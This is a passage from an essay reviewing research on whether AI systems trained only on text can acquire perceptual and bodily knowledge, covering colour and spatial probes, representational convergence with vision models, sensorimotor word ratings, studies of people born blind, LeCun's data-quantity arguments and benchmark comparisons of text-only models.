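A year earlier, Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, had compared the arrangement of colour words in several language models with the arrangement of the same colours in CIELAB. Distances in this colour space approximate the differences people see. The two arrangements matched significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Abdou and colleagues considered a perfect match unlikely because many things besides perception affect how people use colour words. For example, red hair, red wine and red cabbage are different colours. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) later found a much weaker match for abstract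 or subjective colour descriptions.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for place and time in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). Their tool was a linear probe, which is a simple formula that tries to read a fact out of a model's internal numbers. When a model processes the word "Lisbon", it produces a long list of numbers, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The probe multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

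estimated latitude = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + ... + b

The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b that best fit one set of places, then test the formula on places they held back. If it works there too, the model's numbers must already contain something close to a map, because a weighted sum is too simple to produce the geography by itself. Gurnee and Tegmark could read out both the positions of places and when historical figures lived from Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta.

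A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, explains that researchers test for use by changing the internal representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. She also warns that examples of success or failure reveal little about a model's competence until someone has worked out what happens inside it.

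Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models how similar pairs of stimuli were in six areas of perception (pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre) and compared the answers with people's judgments. The two correlated significantly in all six areas. The researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the models' answers alone, as well as the pitch spiral, on which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4 had also trained on images, but its improvement over earlier models was not specific to vision.

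All these experiments used models that are now several years old, so their failures are poor evidence about current systems, although any relation GPT-3 recovered from text can still be learned that way. The experiments also covered areas that people have organised thoroughly in language. Colours have standard names and numerical codes, notes have letters and frequencies, and cities have published coordinates, but the feel of a nut just before its thread strips has no comparable code.

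### Do language models and vision models converge?

If text and images both come from the same world, good enough models of each might learn the same representation of it. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things people perceive are shadows of a single deeper reality. It predicts that networks' representations will become more alike as the networks grow and train on more data, whether they learn from text, images, sound or touch. If the strong form of the hypothesis is true, the choice of training data is mostly a matter of convenience, and text is the most plentiful kind that is easy to use.

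Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented as most similar, and the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar to the picture's own caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten similar pictures. More capable language models had more matches with vision models.

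*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objected that most of the evidence was observational and coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with far more data. On the original 1,024 pairs, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs, the share fell to 0.8%.

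A photograph of a car illustrates why vision and language models agree less as the collection grows. A small collection may contain only a few other cars, so both models pick those. In a huge collection, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a very strict test, but two vision models, or two language models, kept agreeing with each other as the collection grew, so strictness alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement between vision and language also held up when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of it. The two kinds of model therefore agree about broad categories but organise the members of a category differently.

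Studies agree less on whether language models keep getting closer to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it continued as long as the captions were clean and informative, which suggests that short, uninformative captions had hidden some of the progress. Even then, vision and language models matched each other much less closely than two models of the same kind did. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the remaining gap comes from the data, so larger models won't close it. That seems plausible, because a caption omits most of what a photograph shows and often adds things a photograph can't show, such as who owned a car.

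The strong form of the hypothesis now looks unlikely, at least for pictures and captions. There is good support for a weaker form, in which a model trained only on text sorts the world into roughly the same broad categories as a model trained only on pictures. Even this is surprising by the standards of the older debate about grounding.

### Where text falls short

Colour, place and pitch are easy to test, but they are a small part of what people know through their bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested much more of this knowledge in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four language models rate about 4,442 English words and compared the results with existing ratings from more than 4,000 people. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also trained on images.

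The ratings covered 18 features of each word. Seven, such as how pleasant or exciting the word is, how large the thing is, and how easy it is to imagine, didn't refer to a particular sense or body part. Six concerned the senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (the sense of what is going on inside the body). Five concerned action with the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso, and head. For instance, people rated from 0 to 5 how much they experience a flower by smelling it. A model given the same question kept replying that it had no biological body, so the researchers instead asked how much human beings experience a flower that way.

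They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On pleasantness, GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 and GPT-4 0.93. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports a median of 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 across the seven non-sensory features, and 0.35 and 0.57 for the senses and actions together. For actions with the foot or leg, the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.58.

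People don't agree perfectly about such ratings either, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the features on which they found no sign of this.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensory features (out of 7) | Senses (out of 6) | Actions (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
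| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models didn't reach the human level on any sense or any kind of action. But neither did Gemini, despite its images.

A third analysis tested whether the same words came out as similar in people's ratings and in models' ratings. "Pasta" and "roses" might both score highly for smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count as well. The researchers calculated the difference between every pair of words, once from a person's ratings and once from a model's, and correlated the two lists. For the OpenAI models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory features, but about 0.21 lower for actions. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, with no clear difference between senses and actions. The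 paper's main finding is that the correlation is highest for non-sensory features, lower for the senses and lowest for actions. The gap between non-sensory features and the other two is well supported, but the gap between the senses and actions depends mostly on the OpenAI models.

Xu and colleagues suggest that actions might be harder because people seldom describe their movements in words, and because knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does. Another possible reason is that people agree less about actions. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, collected similar ratings and found that a typical person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.64 for the senses but only 0.47 for actions. Low agreement limits how well any model can match people's ratings, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the table already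 takes people's disagreements into account.

Rating single words is also a strange way to measure knowledge. "Table" can mean a piece of furniture or rows of data, and Trott and Bergen found that ratings without context mostly reflect the more dominant meaning. When they put 112 ambiguous words into sentences, GPT-4's ratings agreed reasonably well with people's. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can report which parts of the body people use to kick a ball, because ratings can't test the know-how needed to kick one.

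### Do images explain the difference?

GPT-4 matched people's ratings much better than GPT-3.5 did, and Xu and colleagues think images were a major reason. If they were, GPT-4's lead should be largest on features related to sight. How closely people's ratings on each feature followed their ratings for vision predicted about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's lead, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's lead over PaLM. One of the biggest gains was in rating how easy a word is to imagine, where the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.91.

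This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. Unconfirmed estimates put GPT-3.5 at about 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-4 at about ten times as many. A larger model might simply understand the question better. Some features also had little room for improvement, such as pleasantness, on which GPT-3.5 already scored 0.90.

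Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further evidence that language models struggle with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained only on text, so its result also suggests that a model doesn't need images to reach GPT-4's level of agreement.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) had four OpenAI models rate how strongly 3,611 words relate to each of six senses. GPT-4o, which takes in sound and video as well as images, agreed with people no better than GPT-4, which is probably of similar size. This suggests that adding more kinds of input has little effect on these ratings, though it doesn't test the effect of images, because both models take them.

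Yang and colleagues came closer to a fair test by comparing text-only models with versions that developers had built from them by adding images. Their questions asked, for example, which fruit has the roughest skin, whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Each had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Across four pairs of models, the versions with images scored only 2.3 points higher on average. Size made a much bigger difference. Of two Qwen2 models with images, the larger scored 64% and the smaller, about a tenth of its size, scored 51%.

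Adding images to a finished language model may be a poor way to use them, so these results don't show that images are useless. People scored 86% on the same questions, and the best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, scored 69%. Nearly all the models did worse on visual questions than on the others, especially those that required rotating a shape or imagining a posture. Somebody has probably written down that pineapples are rough, but working out which way a number 7 faces after a 45-degree turn requires something more like a picture, or a good substitute for one.

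Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise a more basic problem with comparing text-only models to models trained on images. If language already contains a great deal of sensory information, a text-only model has had indirect access to the senses. The comparison then measures what images add to people's descriptions, not everything the senses contribute.

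### Training on other people's ratings

Developers may not need images to narrow the gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by training it further on people's ratings of 2,358 words for six senses and five kinds of action. On 1,572 other words, the model's agreement with people about how the words relate to each other rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

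Training on Dutch words and then testing on English ones raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement about actions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. This is hard to explain if the model only memorised ratings or learned how people use a scale from 0 to 5. For a new word such as "shouter", the fine-tuned model gave high ratings for hearing and for the mouth, although its training had not included human ratings of that word. The model must already have had the relevant information, and fine-tuning trained it to use that information for this task. Low scores in rating studies can therefore underestimate what a model has learned.

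When Wu and colleagues trained the model on Yang's multiple-choice questions instead, its ratings improved much less, and those for hearing, smell and several kinds of action didn't improve at all. Even with the more successful training, ratings for smell and taste improved least. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variation in the data, since most words have almost no smell or taste.

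The obvious weakness of this experiment as evidence about an AI without sensors is that GPT-4o-mini had already trained on images, so some of the hidden information may have come from them. Even with that training, its ratings for vision were poor before fine-tuning. Their correlation with people's ratings was −0.08, compared with 0.27 for the text-only GPT-3.5 in the earlier version of Xu's study, although the two studies used different words and instructions. Repeating the experiment with a model that had never trained on images would settle whether they are needed.

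A system without sensors could receive people's ratings of perceptible features as text, but the ratings would improve its knowledge only of the features that somebody had thought to ask about.

### People born blind

When researchers have asked people born blind about colour, their answers have been much closer to those of sighted people than the philosopher John Locke expected. Locke thought that people born blind could not understand colour.

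Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied how young blind children learn language in *Language and Experience* (1985). One of them, Kelli, used words such as "look" and "see" from an early age. When someone asked her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. She also distinguished touching from looking. If an adult told her to touch an object without looking at it, she tapped it, and when she was allowed to look, she explored it with her hands. She had learned from other people's speech that looking is a way of finding out about things, and she applied the word to her own way of doing so.

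Adults born blind also know a lot about colour. *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott's review of this research, reports that their judgments of which colours are alike often correlate closely with those of sighted people, though blind people's judgments vary more. They have learned the arrangement in the pentagon without seeing any of the colours.

In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults who were born blind and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions.

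Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a sparrow is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is brown. A later study from the same group, which Trott describes, found the same kind of reasoning about colour. Blind and sighted people agreed that two strawberries are more likely to be the same colour than two pairs of trousers, and gave similar reasons. Sighted people nearly always said that polar bears' white fur camouflages them in snow, while some blind people said that polar bears are black, to absorb heat. That answer is wrong about the fur but reflects a good understanding of why animals have colours.

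Language models may have the opposite strengths. They have read "white polar bear" thousands of times, so they can get the colour right without such reasoning. Kim and Bedny argued that the text-analysis programs of the time lacked the causal theories people use to make inferences from language. Familiar animals are a poor test of whether current models have such theories, because a correct answer could come from memory. An invented animal with a described habitat and diet would be a better test.

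The research on blindness is strong evidence that people don't need sight to understand visual words, but much weaker evidence that a system could manage without any senses. A blind child can hold a cat, feel its ears and hear it purr. When somebody tells her that a giraffe is as tall as a house, she can connect the words with walls she has touched and stairs she has climbed. In Harnad's terms, she has learned some words directly from the things they name, and can use them to understand descriptions of other things. Blind people also have a lifetime of practice at moving, so studies of them can't tell us whether text can replace experience of action, the area where the OpenAI models did worst.

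A blind adult acquires detailed knowledge of the visible world from a tiny fraction of the language GPT-3 was trained on, with the help of touch, hearing and a body. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. They accept that text alone might eventually be enough to reconstruct knowledge from the other senses, but consider it an inefficient way to learn.

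## What might analog sensing and bodily action supply that text cannot?

People who think an AI needs senses or a body have several reasons, which they often conflate. Some say the senses deliver far more data than text does, or that continuous signals hold detail that symbols lose. Others say that nobody can write a skill down, that abstract thought grows out of seeing and moving, or that only a creature with needs has a reason to do anything. A camera would address some of these objections, but addressing others would take a body or only a different way of training.

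### How much a child sees

The best-known argument about quantity comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. Each eye sends its signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that each fibre carries about one byte a second, which makes 2 megabytes a second for both eyes:

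16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about 115 terabytes, roughly the amount of text used to train a large language model. A person would need about 400,000 years to read that much text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

His earlier figures favoured the child much more. In 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second and the training text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which put the child ahead by about fifty to one. The nerve figure depends on how often the fibres fire. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that each nerve pulse carries about 2 bits, so one byte a second means four pulses a second in each fibre. With strong stimulation a fibre can average 50 pulses a second, which gives 25 megabytes a second for two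 eyes, close to LeCun's earlier figure.

On the newer figures, a child takes in about as much data by age four as the text contains, so the comparison doesn't show that text is too small. Sight is far faster than reading, since nobody could read that much in thousands of lifetimes, but a language model isn't limited to a person's reading speed.

Bytes also measure a signal's size, not how much anyone can learn from it. A child who stares at a wall receives almost the same picture every second. Lex Fridman raised a version of this objection with LeCun, suggesting that language is already highly compressed, and LeCun answered that the environment is much richer than anything people can express in words. LeCun also counts redundancy as an advantage, according to notes by the data scientist Le (2025) in *Model Distillation*. He has a point, because a model that learns by predicting one part of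 its data from another needs those parts to be related. A perfectly compressed file looks random, so it would leave nothing to predict. Videos of falling things resemble one another because gravity works the same way each time, but this regularity also means that the thousandth hour of video teaches much less than the first.

Zheng and Meister instead estimate how much information people's behaviour contains. They count the different things a person could do next, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. A fast typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives a rate of 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to choosing among about 1,000 possible strings of letters each second, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take about 5.5 seconds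 to memorise its arrangement, which is one of about 2⁶⁵ possibilities, so they take in about 12 bits a second. Other tasks give similar figures, though reading and object recognition reach 30 bits a second or more.

At 10 bits a second, four years of waking life come to about 72 megabytes. At LeCun's figure of 2 megabytes a second, the optic nerves deliver that much in 36 seconds.

The 72-megabyte estimate doesn't necessarily cover everything a child learns. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the rate behind it counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. Force doesn't count in typing, because hitting the same key harder doesn't change the page, but it is most of the task for someone tightening a nut. Even so, laboratory tests of movement also give rates of 10 to 12 bits a second. The more serious difficulty is that the rate measures what people do from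 moment to moment, and a brain could store far more than it uses in any one second.

Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning from images adds as much as people suppose. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes. Allowing for head tilts, the kittens saw edges only within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. A kitten that learned this perfectly would have acquired log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Similar regularities in colour and detail also take only a few bits to describe, largely because they are the same everywhere in the field of view. The argument is convincing for the angles of edges, but it is much less clear that a few bits could hold what a child knows about how paper folds or where a thrown ball will land. Nobody knows how much a child learns from sight, though it is probably far less than 115 terabytes.

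Children born blind receive none of this visual data, yet they develop normal intelligence. This is strong evidence against measuring contact with the world in bytes, though it doesn't show that intelligence can develop without such contact, because blind children still have their other senses. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that comparisons like LeCun's should include blind and deafblind people, and should also count the images that current models train on.

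### The object on the table

LeCun also made this argument with an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. If you push a table with an object on it, everybody knows that the object moves too. He believed that no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became.

LeCun was wrong, and this soon became clear. By 2023, users were posting correct answers to his example from ChatGPT, including from the text-only GPT-3.5. A correct answer today is weaker evidence, because the example became famous and later models were probably trained on text about it.

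As with the weight of books and socks, a model can learn the rule from sentences that depend on it without stating it, such as those about waiters carrying trays of glasses. From sentences about people bumping desks and spilling their coffee, it can also learn the exception, that a hard enough push leaves things behind. Physics textbooks state explicitly that an object on a level table moves with it as long as the table's acceleration stays below μg, where μ measures the grip between the two surfaces and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a μ of 0.3, the limit is about 3 metres per second squared.

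Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, would not accept a right answer as proof that the model understands tables. *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (Spiegel, 2025) discusses a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could work out the position of the discs from the model's internal state, which suggested that it had built a picture of the board. Spiegel answers that a list of Othello moves completely determines the position, whereas a description never completely determines the state of the physical world. The Othello model had also learned shortcuts that fail in some games, such as treating one square as empty unless it was played before a certain other square. He suspects that language models work the same way. They could learn that "the fridge is in the apple" is a bad sentence from a huge number of rules about which words go together, without any grasp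 of size.

This explanation becomes harder to believe as the rules cover more cases. Rules that also handle pianos in doorways and whales in bathtubs must somehow encode which things are bigger. The maps and colour wheels recovered from language models suggest that training produces compact structures of this kind. Spiegel is right that text does not fully determine what the world is like, but LeCun's example shows how hard it is to guess which facts text leaves open.

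The failure of the prediction hasn't changed LeCun's general view. He left Meta after it committed heavily to language models, and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict what will happen next, including after an action. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports LeCun's claim that his company's video models can already spot impossible events on a screen. AMI raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In that April lecture, he called language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and complained that almost no AI agents can predict the results of their actions. He thinks that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

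LeCun has a large commercial stake in this argument, so his wording deserves a close look. His word "helpless" is too strong for a system that can describe what happens to a cup when somebody shoves the table, but it is fair if the system has to catch the cup.

### Does digital text lose what analog signals hold?

An analog signal, such as the air pressure in a sound wave, can take any value within its range. A computer stores only a limited set of numbers, so it seems that a digital machine must miss something an ear picks up.

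A digital recorder measures a signal at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to the nearest step on a scale. Both steps can lose information, but engineers can make the losses as small as they like. According to the sampling theorem, if a signal contains no frequency above some limit, measuring it more than twice as often as that limit captures it completely, including everything between the measurements. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second, and a compact disc holds 44,100 measurements for each second of sound. Each extra bit per measurement halves the size of the rounding steps, and a compact disc's 16 bits give 65,536 levels.

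Past a certain point, measuring a signal more precisely only records more noise, in living sensors as well as in microphones. Zheng and Meister report that a cone cell in the eye produces a continuously varying voltage but can transmit only about 270 bits a second. Most neurons further along the pathway communicate in separate pulses. So the brain doesn't work from unlimited analog detail either.

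The important loss happens earlier, when someone describes the signal instead of recording it. The man with the leaking tap might type "it drips and makes a knocking noise", which is 35 bytes. A ten-second mono recording at CD quality takes up 882,000 bytes, and a plumber might be able to tell from it which pipe is loose. Because text can carry any digital signal, the man could paste the recording into the chat window as a list of 441,000 numbers. A text-only system misses the sound only because nobody has recorded it and passed it on.

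A model would also have to know how to interpret the numbers, and one trained on ordinary writing would probably make little of them. LeCun has a more careful argument here about continuous data. A language model predicts the next word by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary, which is manageable with about 100,000 words. No one can list every possible next frame of a video. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10 to the power of 24,000 possible versions. Most of the detail is also unpredictable. Anyone can predict that a pen balanced on its end will fall, but not in which direction, and a system that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

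LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns a simplified representation of a scene, leaving out what it can't predict, and makes predictions within that representation. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which can be used to calculate a gas's pressure without knowing where any molecule is.

One can object that there are also too many possible paragraphs to count, yet language models can write them one word at a time. Developers have tried the same approach with small pieces of images, but LeCun says it doesn't work very well. Whoever is right, the dispute is about how to train a network on digital video, so none of this gives a reason to think that intelligence needs analog hardware.

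### Skill that nobody can write down

Even a perfect recording of a bicycle ride would not teach anyone to ride. Hubert Dreyfus built much of his case against AI on this kind of skill. He and his brother Stuart described how a learner driver starts with rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, then begins to listen to the engine, and eventually just changes gear at the right moment. On their account, expert drivers no longer use the rules, and when asked how they drive, they can only repeat the advice for beginners. If the brothers are right, driving manuals don't contain the skill, and a system that has read all of them still lacks it.

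The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who called such knowledge tacit, liked the example of the bicycle. A cyclist who leans at an angle θ while riding at speed v follows a curve of radius

r = v² / (g × tan θ)

A cyclist moving at 5 metres a second and leaning 10 degrees makes a turn with a radius of about 14 metres. Someone could memorise the formula relating speed, lean and radius and still fall off at the first corner, because they can't sense their own angle to the nearest degree or finish the calculation in time to stay upright.

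A computer with a motion sensor can measure a bicycle's lean and make the necessary calculation hundreds of times a second, and engineers have built bicycles that balance themselves this way. Whether people can write a skill down therefore depends on whether a person or a computer will use the instructions. A text-only AI that knew the physics could write the control program for a bicycle without having ridden one. It would have more trouble with a worn thread or a wet knot, because nobody has good equations for them.

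Dreyfus was arguing against programs that followed explicit rules. Neural networks learn from large numbers of cases, much as his experts do, and their developers usually can't restate the skill as a set of rules. His account of expertise therefore gives some reason for optimism about neural networks, provided they are trained on the right cases. For riding a bicycle, those cases would include what the rider felt and did from moment to moment, and ordinary writing contains almost none of that.

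Even a person who has hands and can practise may gain little from written advice on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices carried out hands-on laboratory work, one group with access to language models from mid-2025 and the other with only the internet. Models of that time were already beating experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but 5.2% of the novices with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

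The groups were nearly equal in size, so that is about four people against five. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a language model to 6 points better. The trial therefore can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the completion rate, or that they lowered it a good deal.

The trial is also an indirect test of whether words can convey manual skill. Both groups had plenty of written advice, so it compared one source of advice with another. More than nine in ten novices in each group failed to finish, as Dreyfus would have expected, but they could have failed because of bad planning or lack of time as well as poor manual skill. A third group with an experienced teacher at the bench would have helped to separate these explanations. Newer models may also give better advice. The trial does show that a model's score on written questions is a poor guide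 to what a beginner can do with its help.

### Is abstract thought built on seeing and moving?

In a 1990 essay, "Elephants Don't Play Chess", Rodney Brooks pointed out that evolution took most of its time to produce creatures that could move about and react to their surroundings. Language and reasoning came very late and developed quickly. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once the older abilities are in place, so he wanted to start with simple robots.

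Two years earlier the roboticist Hans Moravec had described what became known as Moravec's paradox. Making a computer play draughts or do an intelligence test like an adult was comparatively easy, but giving it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was very hard. His explanation was also evolutionary. Seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution has refined them for so long, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard mainly because people are bad at it. LeCun's modern version is that language models can pass the bar exam, but no machine can learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher like a ten-year-old.

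The paradox fits Brooks's view badly, though people often cite it in his support. If abstract thought had to be built on physical skill, machines without that skill should have failed at abstract tasks, but they did those first. LeCun himself now makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning is more or less handling symbols. He calls these cases narrow, but mathematics is among the most abstract kinds of human thought.

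Brooks's supporters can draw on Harnad's hunch that text carries traces of its writers' experience of the world. Even abstract language is full of these traces, as when somebody grasps an idea or a price falls. The models may contain the results of embodied thinking without being able to do such thinking themselves. Spiegel similarly complains that models copy concepts people refined over a very long time and never learn to form durable new ones from a few examples. His worry is reasonable, and tests of existing knowledge can't settle it. But he is criticizing models trained on images as well as text, so his complaint gives little support for adding cameras. He wants systems whose perception and action develop together, through interaction with an environment.

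Part of the disagreement is about how to define AGI. Spiegel's definition, like Wozniak's coffee test, includes physical tasks, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. Tan and Jaiswal, in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, also hold that AGI needs a body. They add that a body is the key to demonstrating AGI convincingly, because no single test of it is generally accepted. That second claim is about what would persuade people, and it could be true even if a system could think perfectly well without a body.

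The case that action is necessary is stronger for learning about causes. Someone who only watches a barometer will notice that the needle drops before a storm. The obvious way to find out whether the needle causes the storm is to push it down and see if it rains. LeCun and Manyika describe eight-month-old babies who throw one toy after another from a highchair, apparently to check that gravity applies to all of them. In the 2022 interview, LeCun said that a system would have to act to learn such causal models. He had also said that babies learn an enormous amount in their first months mostly by observation, since they can hardly do anything yet. He allowed that watching other people act might be a substitute, but he didn't see how to build that into a machine.

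Text describes a vast number of people's actions and their results, such as a householder tightening a nut and making a leak worse. These reports are selective and sometimes false, and none of them may cover the particular tap that is leaking now. A system that can choose its own next experiment has an advantage over one that can only read. It needs a body for this only when the experiment is physical and nobody is willing to carry it out for the system.

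### Do motives need a body?

The case for bodily needs starts from the fact that a living body can starve, overheat or bleed, so some events matter to it before it has learned anything. A thirsty person, for example, wants water without working out why it would be good. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 that people have a built-in system that measures things such as pain and hunger, and a learned one that predicts how a situation will turn out. A child who burns her hand on a hot stove learns to avoid it, and later avoids even the smell of scorching. If all of a person's aims grow out of bodily feelings, a system that never had such feelings would have nothing from which to develop aims.

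A machine does need a starting point for ranking outcomes, but that can be a numerical reward. If programmers reward a chess program for winning, it can learn to value strong positions long before the game ends. In people, evolution supplied the outside ranking that Ma and Narayanan ask for, and programmers can supply it in a machine. Even curiosity doesn't depend on hunger or pain. LeCun and Manyika describe it as trying the actions whose results one can least predict, which a program could do with files or equations.

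A system without a body would lack the experience of having a person's motives. Hunger, for example, gets worse when people ignore it, and it competes with sleep and work. A text-only system can learn that people skip lunch to meet a deadline, but it has never had to do so. This leaves a gap in human-like understanding but doesn't obviously limit the system's ability to pursue a goal.

A robot body alone wouldn't close the gap. A robot with a low battery looks for a charger only if somebody has programmed or trained it to, and otherwise it stops.

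## How far can a system get through text and digital environments alone?

Some developers still build strong language models that cannot take images as input. If good thinking depends on senses, these models should fall far behind models released around the same time that can. This comparison is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on the question, although the models also differ in many other ways.

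### Models that take no images

Two of the strongest text-only models come from China, and anyone can download them. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, and their model card lists text as their only modality (DeepSeek, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released later that year, also takes text as input and outputs text, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a report by DeepLearning.AI.

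DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the larger V4 model with three rivals that take images. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (text only) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 57.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
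| Competition mathematics (HMMT, February 2026) | 95.2 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 94.7 |
| Very hard competition mathematics (Apex) | 38.3 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 93.5 | 88.8 | no result | 91.7 |
| Jobs at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |

V4-Pro ranks first in programming, last in science, and in between on the rest. DeepSeek estimates that the model's reasoning is three to six months behind that of the best models. That would be a very small gap if the model lacked something essential to thought.

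Developers choose which tests to report, so independent results are stronger evidence. Zeng, Lv and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5* that an earlier Z.ai model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the Text Arena and Code Arena, where people vote on the models' answers. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional office work that the firm Artificial Analysis ran itself, Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* lists ratings of 1,769 for GLM-5.3, 1,743 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 1,730 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the ratings work like those in chess, GLM-5.3's 26-point lead over Fable 5 means winning about 54 comparisons in 100. GLM-5.3 did much worse at exploiting software flaws, scoring 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 for the best rival in the table.

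These models differ in size, data, budget and post-training, the further training that follows the initial learning from text. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are text-only models built on the same base model, but further training raised the score on DeepSWE, a programming test, from 46.2 for GLM-5.2 to 66.9 for GLM-5.3. Claude Opus 4.8, which takes images, scored 58.0, between the two. A difference this large from post-training alone could easily hide any effect of images, positive or negative.

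Even text-only models are influenced indirectly by pictures. DeepSeek's training data includes public web pages, which contain many image captions and, by now, a lot of writing by chatbots that trained on images.

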